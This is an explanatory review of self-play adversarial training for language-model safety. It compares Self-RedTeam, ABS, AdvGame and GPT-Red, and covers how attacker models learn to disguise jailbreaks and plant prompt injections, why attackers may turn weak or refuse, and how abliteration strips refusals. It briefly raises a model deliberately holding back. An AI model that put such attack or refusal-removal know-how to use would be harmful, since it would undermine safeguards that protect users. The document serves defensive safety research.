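# Weak or cooperative attackers in self-play adversarial training of language models

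## How attacker–defender training works and how an attacker can fail

Attacker–defender training is a method for making language models harder to misuse. An attacker model writes inputs meant to make a defender model fail, and the defender learns to withstand them while still doing its ordinary work. Most of these inputs are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to answer what it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task.

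Searching for such failures is called red teaming, and people have done much of it by hand. A model that trains on a fixed set of attacks soon overfits. It learns the patterns in that set and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI point out in *GPT-Red*. An attacker that keeps learning can supply new attacks throughout training, but if those attacks are weak, the defender learns to beat only weak attacks, and its scores during training may still look excellent.

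The attacker and the defender both learn by reinforcement learning. A model writes something, a judge (a classifier, another language model or a program) scores it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to what the model might write next, given the text so far.

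### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced the Self-RedTeam training method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

Each round starts from a seed prompt, a plain request from the public WildJailbreak collection. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 of them, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones imitate the form of the harmful ones. For example, a request for a program that deletes government files is matched with a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker must make a harmful seed stealthier while keeping its intent, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything. Half of the seeds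 of each kind go straight to the defender unchanged, so that it also practises on plain requests.

The attacker reasons privately before it rewrites the prompt, and the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The defender then does its own hidden reasoning and replies. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, gives the exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

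The labels determine the rewards. Suppose the seed is harmful, the attacker hides it in a long story, and the defender refuses. The defender gains one reward for a harmless reply and another for correctly refusing, and the attacker loses the same amounts. If the defender provides the harmful material instead, it loses both amounts and the attacker gains them. If the seed is harmless and the defender refuses, the defender gains for a harmless reply, but the attacker gains for the needless refusal. The attacker also earns a separate faithfulness reward for keeping the seed's harmful or harmless intent.

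After each batch of rounds, the training procedure compares each output's reward with the average for its role. It then updates the shared parameters to make the better outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues found it critical to compute the averages separately for attacker and defender, because the same parameters have to learn from opposite rewards. The updated model then plays both sides of the next batch.

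### What the game promises

Apart from the extra rewards for faithfulness and correct formatting, this is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, according to the judge's definition of safety.

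In the proof, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one, including a bare refusal, scores 0 or more. If the defender at equilibrium still answered one prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an end point and does not guarantee that training reaches it. The step most likely to fail in practice is the one where the attacker sends the bad prompt every time, because a real attacker has to find that prompt first. If it never does, the defender's score stays high and training leaves the unsafe reply uncorrected. In a talk on the same work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) expressed the hope that each patch by the defender pushes the attacker toward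 more varied attacks, until they cover the whole space. The theorem cannot establish whether attackers behave this way during training.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) dispute the zero-sum framing, arguing that the attacker's and defender's goals are distinct but not exact opposites.

### Four ways to arrange the training

The simplest arrangement trains an attacker against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues did this for comparison with self-play. The attacker kept succeeding but had almost stopped exploring by the end. Of 248 sampled attacks, 86.3% used the same tactic, setting the request inside a detailed narrative. In the self-play version, no tactic exceeded 30%. Jaques's explanation is that a static target has some best exploit, and an attacker looking for it keeps returning to it.

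The reverse arrangement trains a defender on fixed attacks, which is close to standard safety training. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this defender quickly became nearly perfect on its training prompts but did much worse on adversarial prompts from outside that set. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful replies to 74% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts before training, 51% after training on fixed prompts, and 27% after self-play. The attacker's adaptation may not explain the whole gap between the last two figures. The training prompts came from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so the self-play defender had practised on rewritten requests and the other apparently had not. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples.

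Another arrangement trains two separate models together. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, updates both in every iteration. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, the defender answers each version twice, and the judge picks the better of two candidates instead of scoring each one. Other systems update the models in turn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026) first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between updating the attacker and the defender.

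GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, trains alongside a population of defenders, and its rounds for prompt injections are longer than Self-RedTeam's. The attacker may write in one place in the defender's task, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. A check gives zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules, and the defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the task.

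In the remaining arrangement, shared-weight self-play, one model plays both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam. This removes the need for a second model, but Paulus and colleagues see limits in having a model attack itself, as do La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) in *The Attacker in the Mirror*.

Training an attacker and defender together does not by itself keep the attacks varied. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared an attacker whose defender kept learning with one whose defender never changed. After twelve updates, the first attacker had kept 89% of its original variety and the second about 50%. Defender updates thus seem to delay the loss of variety, though Tava ran each condition only once. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their attacker's variety tends to collapse over training. Self-RedTeam's results are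 more hopeful, but the set-ups differ in too many ways (shared weights, hidden reasoning, the reward, the learning algorithm) to attribute the disagreement to any one of them.

### Easy, repetitive and defender-friendly attacks

An attack is easy when it makes a real attempt at the harmful goal but the defender can already resist it. For example, an attacker might try a role-play, then a claim of authority, then a request split into innocent-looking parts, and the defender might refuse them all. These attacks are varied and all pursue the goal, but none succeeds. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports something similar early in its runs. Over the first three updates, the median success rate in training was about 4%, while in one run the attacks had become 66% more spread out than the untrained attacker's.

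Attacks are repetitive when they keep to one or a few kinds, however strong they are. For example, an attacker may find that a long fictional frame defeats the defender and then put every seed into one. Each attack exposes a real failure, but the defender learns about fictional frames and little else. The later part of Tava's runs fits this pattern. Variety ended at 61 to 63% of its starting level in all three runs, while the attacker's first-try success against an untouched copy of the defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points over the same period. So a rising success rate does not show that the attacks are still varied.

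A defender-friendly attack is easy to handle because the attacker has removed the harmful request. For example, the seed might ask for working instructions for a crime, while the rewritten prompt asks why the crime is illegal. The defender answers helpfully, and is right to do so. An attacker's refusal to write anything has the same effect. An attacker that declines a third of its seeds could still look strong if it were judged only by what it writes, because its attacks on the rest could be hard and inventive. But if the declined seeds all concern a few topics, the defender gets no adversarial practice on those topics.

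Papers sometimes describe attackers as cooperating or colluding with the defender, but they usually mean an effect of training, not intent or communication. In Self-RedTeam, for example, Liu and colleagues saw some Llama models refuse to write attacks when playing the attacker. This is about the worst move under the game's rules. When the seed is harmful, the judge finds a harmless prompt and a harmless, willing reply, so the attacker loses on harm, refusal and faithfulness. The rewards give the attacker no reason to help the defender, and neither role can see the other's reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's earlier safety training, which affects the attacker because the two roles share parameters. Attackers can also refuse when the roles use separate models, as in the work of Paulus and colleagues, who replaced their Llama attacker with a version stripped of its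 refusals because the ordinary one would not write attacks. A model that recognised its situation and held back on purpose would be a different case, and showing this would require separate evidence.

### Why a falling success rate is ambiguous

The number that people watch during such a run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks on which the judge finds that the defender failed. Suppose it starts at 60% and ends at 5%. The defender may have learned to resist strong attacks. Or the attacker may have deteriorated, into easy attacks or refusals, while the defender stayed much as it was. The training log is the same in both cases. The difference appears only when someone pairs models from different moments of the run, as in these invented figures:

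| Pairing | ASR if the defender improved | ASR if the attacker got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker, starting defender | 60% | 60% |
| Final attacker, final defender | 5% | 5% |
| Starting attacker, final defender | 3% | 58% |
| Final attacker, starting defender | 75% | 6% |

An ordinary training log records the values in the top two rows. Both explanations can also be partly true of a real run. A level ASR is no easier to interpret, because both sides may be improving at the same pace or neither may be improving.

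Wallace and colleagues saw the ASR dip repeatedly during self-play. They interpreted each dip as the defender learning to stop the attacker's current strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another. The dips alone could equally reflect a weakening attacker. However, they also tested attackers from several points in the run against defenders from other points, and later attackers did better against nearly all of those defenders, which supports their interpretation. Tava's use of an untouched defender serves the same purpose, because when the defender doesn't change, any change in success must come from the attacker.

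In Self-RedTeam, the share of the defender's replies to its own attacker that are harmless settles near 100% during training. But X-Teaming, an automated method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation and had no part in the training, still succeeded on 62 to 80% of its goals against the three trained Qwen models, down from 76 to 88% before training. The defenders had improved, but by far less than the training curve alone would suggest.

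Pairing attackers and defenders from different points in training can also mislead. A low figure in the bottom row of the table doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker is weak, because it may have specialised in the current defender's flaws and become worse at exploiting the old defender's. Wallace and colleagues found this kind of specialisation when they trained attackers alone. The attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others.

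## Choosing between shared and separate weights

Developers setting up attacker–defender training have to decide early whether to use one model for both roles or a separate model for each. Sharing one model takes fewer resources to train, but it may make the attacker weak, because every update that improves the defender also changes the attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues have turned this worry into a formal argument. They claim that when both roles update the same parameters, training collapses into "self-consistency", which roughly means that the model's attacks and replies come to suit each other, so the attacks stop challenging the defender. They therefore give each role its own small set of trainable parameters. This produced stronger attackers in their tests, but their argument has a gap, and sharing parameters may not be why the other attackers were weaker.

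### The argument from the summed update

Let r be the defender's reward for one exchange. In the simplified game that La Malfa and colleagues analyse, r is −1 if the reply is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe, and the attacker receives −r. When one model plays both roles, each update adds together what the two roles want, averaged over many exchanges:

update = average of r × [∇ log π(reply) − ∇ log π(attack)]

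Here π(attack) is the probability that the model gives to the attack, and π(reply) is the probability that it gives to the reply after reading the attack. ∇ log π(reply) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that reply more likely. The first term, which La Malfa and colleagues call Force 1, improves the defence. The second, Force 2, improves the attacks, and it has a minus sign because the attacker gains when the defender loses.

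When the defender resists an attack, it earns a positive reward. Force 1 then makes the safe reply more likely, and Force 2 makes the failed attack less likely. The paper interprets this as the model learning to avoid prompts it can already handle, when it should be discovering stronger ones. If the attack succeeds, Force 2 reinforces the attack and Force 1 suppresses the reply that let it through. Both forces act on the same parameters at the same time. The paper argues that they therefore conflict, and that the model stagnates at a compromise where it plays both roles badly.

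Much of this would also happen with two separate models. Any attacker trained by reinforcement learning becomes less likely to repeat attacks that fail, which leads it to try others. When an attack succeeds against a separate defender, training reinforces the attack in one model and suppresses the unsafe reply in the other. Only a conflict between these two updates would be specific to shared weights, and the signs of the rewards don't show that such a conflict occurs.

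The reason is that the two forces act on different texts in different contexts. The model writes the attack after reading the attacker's instructions and the reply after reading the defender's. La Malfa and colleagues leave these instructions out of their derivation and say that this loses no generality, but here it does. If a model worked like a lookup table, with a separate entry for every context, it could play both roles without the two forces ever acting on the same entry. A neural network uses the same parameters for many contexts, so some interference is likely, but its size and direction have to be measured.

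### Testing the derivation

The paper then uses gradients and inner products to calculate how a step that improves the defender affects the attacker. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that objective fastest. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions.

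According to La Malfa and colleagues, a small step along the defender's gradient changes the attacker's objective in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. They add that when the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker.

Under the paper's own definitions, however, the gradients can't be aligned. The attacker's objective is the negative of the defender's, so its gradient is the negative of the defender's gradient. The full gradients therefore sum to zero, which isn't the update shown above, and their inner product is never positive. This follows simply from the game being zero-sum, which is equally true with two separate models, so it can't be evidence that sharing weights does harm.

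The update shown above is still a fair description of training, because in practice each role learns only from its own text. So it helps to split the gradients by role. Let g_D be the push that improves the defender's replies to the current attacks, and g_A the push that improves the attacks on the current defender. The update is then g_D + g_A, while the full gradient of the attacker's objective is g_A − g_D. If only the defender takes a step, of size η, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

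η × (−|g_D|² + g_A·g_D)

where |g_D|² is the squared length of g_D and g_A·g_D is the inner product. The first term is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, and it would be there with separate weights. Only the second term comes from sharing. It captures how practice at defending changes the model's attacks.

The second term could be positive or negative. It would be positive if learning to recognise disguised requests also teaches the model to disguise them, and negative if learning to refuse harmful requests makes the model reluctant to write attacks.

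A small example shows how much depends on the sign of the inner product of g_A and g_D. The numbers are invented, and the example does not come from La Malfa and colleagues. Suppose the model has two parameters and g_D = (2, 1). With shared weights, g_A might be (1, 0), which partly agrees with g_D, or (−1, 0), which partly opposes it. With separate weights, each update changes only its own model's parameters, so the inner product is zero. In the table, attack strength is the attacker's score against a frozen copy of the current defender, and defence strength is the defender's score against a frozen copy of the current attacker. All changes are in multiples of η.

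| | Separate weights | Shared, pushes agree | Shared, pushes oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product g_A·g_D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Attacker's objective after a step by the defender alone | −5 | −3 | −7 |
| Attack strength after both roles take a step | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Defence strength after both roles take a step | +5 | +7 | +3 |
| Defender's score in the game after both take a step | +4 | +4 | +4 |

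In the last column, the attacker gets worse even though training is meant to improve it. This is the soft attacker La Malfa and colleagues have in mind. In the column before it, sharing makes both roles improve faster than they would with separate weights. The bottom row is the same in every column because sharing changes attack and defence strength by equal amounts, which cancel in the game. So a builder who watched only the score during training couldn't tell a helpful overlap from a harmful one.

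The calculation also shows that the attacker can get worse only if the defender's update to the shared weights is larger than the attacker's. If the two updates are equally large, the worst case is that they point in exactly opposite directions and neither role improves. These results hold for small steps in the simplified game. Real training also includes rewards for format and faithfulness, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and an optimiser that rescales the updates.

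The paper doesn't show which column describes Self-RedTeam. An appendix sets out the algebra for separate parameters but contains no measured gradients. Its equation gives the effect of a defender's step on the defender's own objective, whereas the equation for shared weights gives the effect on the attacker's objective, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. It would be fairly simple to measure the gradients by computing g_D and g_A on the same batch and recording their inner product as training proceeds.

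### Two adapters on one frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains two add-ons, one for each role.

The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method. The layers of a language model multiply their input by large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix. The width of the thin matrices is the rank of the add-on, and a higher rank allows a more complex correction. For the 14-billion-parameter (14B) Qwen model at rank 32, ABS adds about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the total.

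The model uses the attacker's adapter when it attacks and the defender's adapter when it defends. A training step on one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the inner product in the calculation above is zero. The roles still influence each other because each learns from the other's latest output. The seed prompts, judge and basic rewards follow Self-RedTeam.

La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers by having each rewrite 100 harmful requests for the same target, the Qwen model before either kind of training. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the target had given substantive harmful help. For the 3B model, the ABS attacker succeeded on 35% of requests and the Self-RedTeam attacker on 18%. For the 7B model, the figures were 24% and 9%.

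The target was the same each time, so these differences must come from the attackers. Their size is uncertain, though, because there were only 100 requests. Rough 95% ranges, calculated from the percentages, are 5 to 29 points for the 3B gap and 5 to 25 points for the 7B gap. Variation between training runs could widen those ranges.

Part of the 3B gap seems to come from the Self-RedTeam attacker often failing to write a usable prompt, according to a GPT-5.4 analysis of the results that La Malfa and colleagues ran. The attacker would instead comment on making the prompt more detailed, which left the target with no harmful request to answer. This was a much smaller problem at 7B, where Self-RedTeam attacks were usually coherent but many were too short or too thinly disguised. ABS attacks were also longer, averaging about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 7B, against 90 for Self-RedTeam.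 The analysis is one model's reading of the transcripts, so these explanations are tentative.

A larger difficulty is that ABS differs from Self-RedTeam in two ways. It separates the roles, and it trains small adapters on a frozen model instead of fine-tuning every parameter. The second change could matter by itself, because full fine-tuning may damage a small model's general abilities, including its ability to follow the attacker's instructions. The 3B Self-RedTeam model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the ABS model scored 73.8%. Training a single adapter to play both roles would have shown how much of the gain comes from separation, but La Malfa and colleagues did not report that comparison.

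La Malfa and colleagues also ran a cross-play test, again with 100 requests, in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. ABS attackers beat Self-RedTeam defenders on 17% of requests at 3B and 18% at 7B. Self-RedTeam attackers beat ABS defenders on 6% at both sizes. They conclude that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive. But the attacker and the defender both change between these pairings, so the gap could come from a better attacker, a better defender or both.

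The earlier test helps to separate these explanations. At 7B, the ABS attacker succeeded 2.7 times as often as the Self-RedTeam attacker against the same target and three times as often in cross-play, so the difference between the attackers could account for nearly all of the cross-play gap at that size. At 3B, the ratio rises from 1.9 in the earlier test to 2.8 in cross-play, so a difference between the defenders could explain more of the gap. These ratios are only a rough guide because they rest on as few as six successful attacks. Also testing each attacker against its own method's defender would have given a firmer answer.

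### Did stronger attackers produce stronger defenders?

A stronger attacker is useful here only if it leads to a stronger defender. La Malfa and colleagues tested the trained defenders on standard collections of harmful prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for four of these collections, where lower is better.

| Test | 3B Self-RedTeam | 3B ABS | 7B Self-RedTeam | 7B ABS | 14B Self-RedTeam | 14B ABS |
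|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| Do Anything Now | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

At 3B, ABS is clearly better. At 7B, the two methods perform about equally on these tests, even though the ABS attacker was more than twice as successful against the common target. On another test, StrongREJECT, ABS does much better at 7B, scoring 64% against Self-RedTeam's 37% (higher is better). At 14B, Self-RedTeam does better on three of the four tests in the table. On plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest, the 14B ABS defender is slightly worse than the untrained model, with an ASR of 2.2% against 1.7%.

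This pattern suggests that sharing weights doesn't always deprive the defender of pressure. One possible explanation is that a larger model has room to keep the two roles apart, so they interfere less. Another is that small adapters become a limitation as the model grows. Or the 3B result may mostly reflect the damage that full fine-tuning did to the smallest model.

ABS also had its own problem, because adapter training sometimes broke down and left the model writing nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks. With rank-32 adapters on the 7B model, the HarmBench ASR rose from 19% after 50 steps to 98% after 100. Over the same period, compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of needless refusals, fell from 90% to 3%. At rank 16, training on the same model remained stable for 100 steps. If the broken model was writing nonsense, its 98% ASR probably reflects missing refusals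 rather than useful help with harmful requests. Saving earlier versions and reading samples of the output would help to detect and recover from this failure, since the ASR alone would make a broken model look dangerously compliant.

### The case for sharing weights

The simplest argument for sharing weights is that it saves memory. Fully training two models means storing two sets of parameters, along with the gradients and the optimiser's running averages for each. Liu and colleagues present Self-RedTeam as a replacement for ordinary safety training and say it needs little extra machinery or computation. La Malfa and colleagues concede that sharing improves stability and performance.

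Adapters weaken the compute argument for shared weights, however. Since the large model stays frozen, ABS trains far fewer parameters than Self-RedTeam does. Training the 14B model took about five hours on three NVIDIA H200 processors. Training two full models takes more compute. Paulus and colleagues gave each AdvGame run, with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, up to 48 hours on 16 of the same processors. The systems use different learning algorithms, so the times aren't a controlled comparison, but they do show that training the roles separately doesn't have to double the compute.

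Sharing weights also relies on the separate reward averages that Liu and colleagues compute for attacker and defender. Suppose three attacks earn −2, −2 and 0, so the defender's replies earn +2, +2 and 0. The third attack is the best and the third reply is the worst. If training compared every reward with the overall average of 0, it would make the two failed attacks less likely and the two good replies more likely, but it would neither encourage the best attack nor discourage the worst reply. With separate averages, the best attack is 1.33 above the attackers' average of −1.33, so training makes it more likely. The worst reply is 1.33 below the defenders' average of +1.33, so training makes it less likely.

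Liu and colleagues also divide by the spread of rewards in each role, which helps to keep one role's rewards from swamping the other's. This may give partial protection against the worst case in the earlier calculation, where the attacker gets worse because the defender's push is longer, but rewards on the same scale can still produce pushes of different lengths. Normalisation also doesn't change whether the two pushes agree or oppose each other.

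Sharing weights might also help each role learn from the other. Human security researchers often become better at defence by practising attack, and a positive inner product would be the equivalent in a shared model. So far this benefit is only a possibility, as is the harmful interference that La Malfa and colleagues suspect.

### Two full models in AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues reject sharing weights for reasons that overlap with those of La Malfa and colleagues. They argue that shared parameters can entangle the attacker's and defender's objectives and bias the attacker's exploration, which may make attacks less varied and less difficult or lead the attacker to refuse.

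They also object that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. In a shared model, the attacking skill remains after training, and anyone who supplies the attacker's instructions might be able to use it. "Necessarily" may be too strong, because being able to write a jailbreak isn't the same as being willing to answer one, and a company that controls access to the model could block those instructions. The objection is stronger when a developer publishes the weights. With two models, or two adapters, the developer can publish the defender and keep the attacker private.

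In AdvGame's Qwen experiments, both models start from Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues tried several learning algorithms, two of which are most relevant to the choice between shared and separate weights.

AdvGame-DPO-MD performs best overall. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the candidate that the judge prefers more likely relative to the one it rejects. The models that generate these candidates use a moving average of recent parameters, which smooths out sudden changes. The other version, AdvGame-GRPO, uses group relative policy optimisation. The judge scores each output, as in Self-RedTeam, and the current model generates the text. Paulus and colleagues describe this as their closest version to Self-RedTeam, and name the separate models and a reward that isn't zero-sum as the main differences.

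The table gives their ASR figures for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. In the last three rows, an outside method attacked each defender directly. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite an attack repeatedly in readable prose. GCG searches for character strings, often meaningless to humans, that make the model comply.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-GRPO | AdvGame-DPO-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
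| HarmBench, adversarial | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 11.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 38.6 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 25.3 |

These figures aren't comparable with La Malfa and colleagues', even where the test has the same name. The original 7B model scores 69.6% on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts in Paulus and colleagues' paper and 89.7% in La Malfa and colleagues'. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge and asked it whether a reply was harmful, whereas in the original version of the test suite the judge was asked whether the model had refused.

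The most striking comparison is on HarmBench, where the attack success rate is 16.8% against Self-RedTeam and 4.7% against AdvGame-DPO-MD. Using separate models can't explain all of that difference, because AdvGame-GRPO also uses them and its rate is 14.9%, only 1.9 points lower than Self-RedTeam's. The other 10.2 points appear with the change of learning method from GRPO to DPO-MD.

Other tests are more favorable to separate weights. AdvGame-GRPO already achieves more than half of the improvement on WildJailbreak and about three-quarters of it against PAIR. But this version also uses a different reward and a different judge, so those gains can't be attributed entirely to separate weights either. AdvGame-GRPO does worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG and on plain requests.

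Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame-DPO-MD one at a time, keeping the models separate throughout. When the judge scored outputs individually instead of comparing them in pairs, the HarmBench ASR rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Without the moving average, the HarmBench ASR rose to 19.9% and the WildJailbreak ASR rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, both worse than Self-RedTeam's. Separate weights therefore don't guarantee a better defender, and other choices can outweigh them. The moving average doesn't always help either, since with GRPO it raised the HarmBench ASR from 14.9% to 33.6%.

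In another of these tests, Paulus and colleagues trained an attacker only to write prompts in the right format, with no reward for successful attacks. The defender trained against it had a HarmBench ASR of 5.1%, almost as low as the full system's 4.7%. On WildJailbreak, however, its ASR was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full system. Training the attacker to succeed therefore helped, but the benefit was so small on HarmBench that a builder who relied on that benchmark alone could conclude the training was a waste of computation.

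The results differ again for Llama 3.1 8B. AdvGame-GRPO has the lowest HarmBench ASR, at 1.7%, with AdvGame-DPO-MD at 7.4% and Self-RedTeam at 14.9%. But the GRPO defender seems to have gained much of its safety by refusing, since it complied with only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam and 98.8% for the original model. The Llama comparison is also less direct because AdvGame's attacker started from the version of Llama without refusals.

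Given ten tries at each request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender. This comparison favors AdvGame's defender, which had trained against the same attacker. The PAIR and TAP results are better evidence that the AdvGame defender is more robust, because its training used neither method.

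### Other systems and the choice in practice

MAGIC, a 2026 system by Wen, He and colleagues, uses separate attacker and defender models and updates all their parameters. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *ACEA*, a paper on a platform for matching attackers against defenders, that this separation is meant to avoid conflicts in optimisation. ABS has the same motive. La Malfa and colleagues say their own work differs from MAGIC in treating those conflicts theoretically and in using small adapters.

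According to Shen and colleagues, CHASE, by Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, trains its attack and defence policies with GRPO but treats the target model as a black box. It only sends the target text and reads the replies, so it doesn't need the target's weights. That could suit a developer who has to protect a model without being able to retrain it, but it also means that the question of sharing weights with the target doesn't arise. Shen and colleagues also list *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, among the methods that train both sides by reinforcement learning. Its full title describes it as safety alignment through self-play and "reflective experience replay". These designs show that researchers take the possibility of conflict seriously, but they don't show how much harm sharing weights does.

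A controlled experiment would start from one model and hold the seed prompts, rewards, judge and learning algorithm fixed. It would compare one fully fine-tuned model playing both roles with two fully fine-tuned models, one for each role, and then make the same comparison with adapters. It would test every attacker against the same frozen defenders and every defender against the same held-out attackers. Repeating each arrangement several times would show whether the differences exceeded the variation between runs. Neither the ABS nor the AdvGame experiments do this, so they are stronger evidence for particular systems than for separate weights in general.

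Without such an experiment, two adapters are a reasonable starting point, particularly for a small model. They add little overhead, rule out one possible cause of a weak attacker, and let the builder set a different learning rate for each role. The main risk is that training breaks down, but the builder can usually catch this by reading the output. At 14B, the results give no clear reason to abandon a shared-weight system that already works.

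A builder who shares weights can check whether the two roles interfere with each other. If the inner product of their gradients stays negative, defence practice is holding the attacker back. If the attacker also stops improving against a frozen copy of the starting defender, separating the roles is worth trying. Two full models require the most resources, but unlike two adapters on a common base, they allow the attacker to start from a different model.

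## Starting from a model that is willing and able to attack

The choice of starting model matters because earlier safety training can stop a model from attacking. When asked to disguise a harmful request, such a model may refuse or write something milder than the original. These are the most obvious kinds of defender-friendly attack.

### Refusing to attack

Developers usually tell the attacker that its work is legitimate. AdvGame's instructions describe the model as a red-teaming assistant for an AI safety organisation, and Self-RedTeam's describe it as a helpful assistant that developers use to generate adversarial prompts. Llama 3.1 8B still refused to attack in AdvGame despite these instructions, but Paulus and colleagues could use the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B as an attacker without removing its refusals.

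A model's willingness to attack may also depend on the type of attack. Wallace and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 to write prompt injections without training it as an attacker, and the model did about as well as human red-teamers. So a production model may be willing to plant a misleading instruction in a simulated email even if it would refuse to disguise a request for weapons advice.

Refusing gets the attacker less reward than a good attack, so reinforcement learning can reduce refusals, but only if the model sometimes attacks. In AdvGame, for example, the attacker writes two versions of each seed, and a judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's intent. If only one does, training makes that version more likely and the other less likely. If neither does, neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything from that seed.

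Suppose the attacker refuses 98% of the time, independently for each version, and the judge correctly marks refusals as unfaithful. The attacker will refuse both versions for about 96% of seeds, leaving only about 4% with one refusal and one attack for training to compare. At a refusal rate of 50%, half the seeds would provide that comparison, and at 100%, none would. This can also happen within a single topic. If the model refuses every seed about biological weapons but attacks on everything else, it can only learn to attack on that topic by generalising from the others.

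When the attacker in Self-RedTeam refuses a seed, the defender still receives it unchanged, as an easy example. This gives the defender some practice with harmful requests, but not with disguised ones.

These refusals are not evidence that a model held back on purpose, because the models declined openly and their safety training is enough to explain why.

### Removing the refusals

One solution is to start from a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them. Wallace and colleagues did this in their controlled experiments, where an internal helpful-only model attacked a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training also included ordinary tasks to preserve abilities such as following instructions.

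Developers outside the large companies can rarely get a helpful-only version of a strong model, but they can use an abliterated one. Abliteration usually means finding a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, then editing the weights to suppress it. Paulus and colleagues ran their abliterated Llama attacker and the ordinary model on the same benchmarks, which shows what abliteration changed. All figures are percentages.

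| Test | Ordinary Llama | Abliterated Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to plain HarmBench requests | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Harmful replies to adversarial WildJailbreak prompts | 58.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| ArenaHard (quality of open-ended answers) | 33.6 | 24.1 |

Abliteration made the model less capable but far more willing to help with harmful requests, so it is still more useful as an attacker than a stronger model that always refuses. The 12-point drop on BBH is a concern because an attacker has to disguise the seed while keeping its intent. The benchmarks don't measure attack writing directly, so the model's ability to write attacks could have fallen by less or more than these figures suggest.

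### Can a willing attacker become a safe defender?

If the attacker and defender share weights, removing the attacker's refusals also removes the defender's, and training has to rebuild them. This is one reason Paulus and colleagues use two models.

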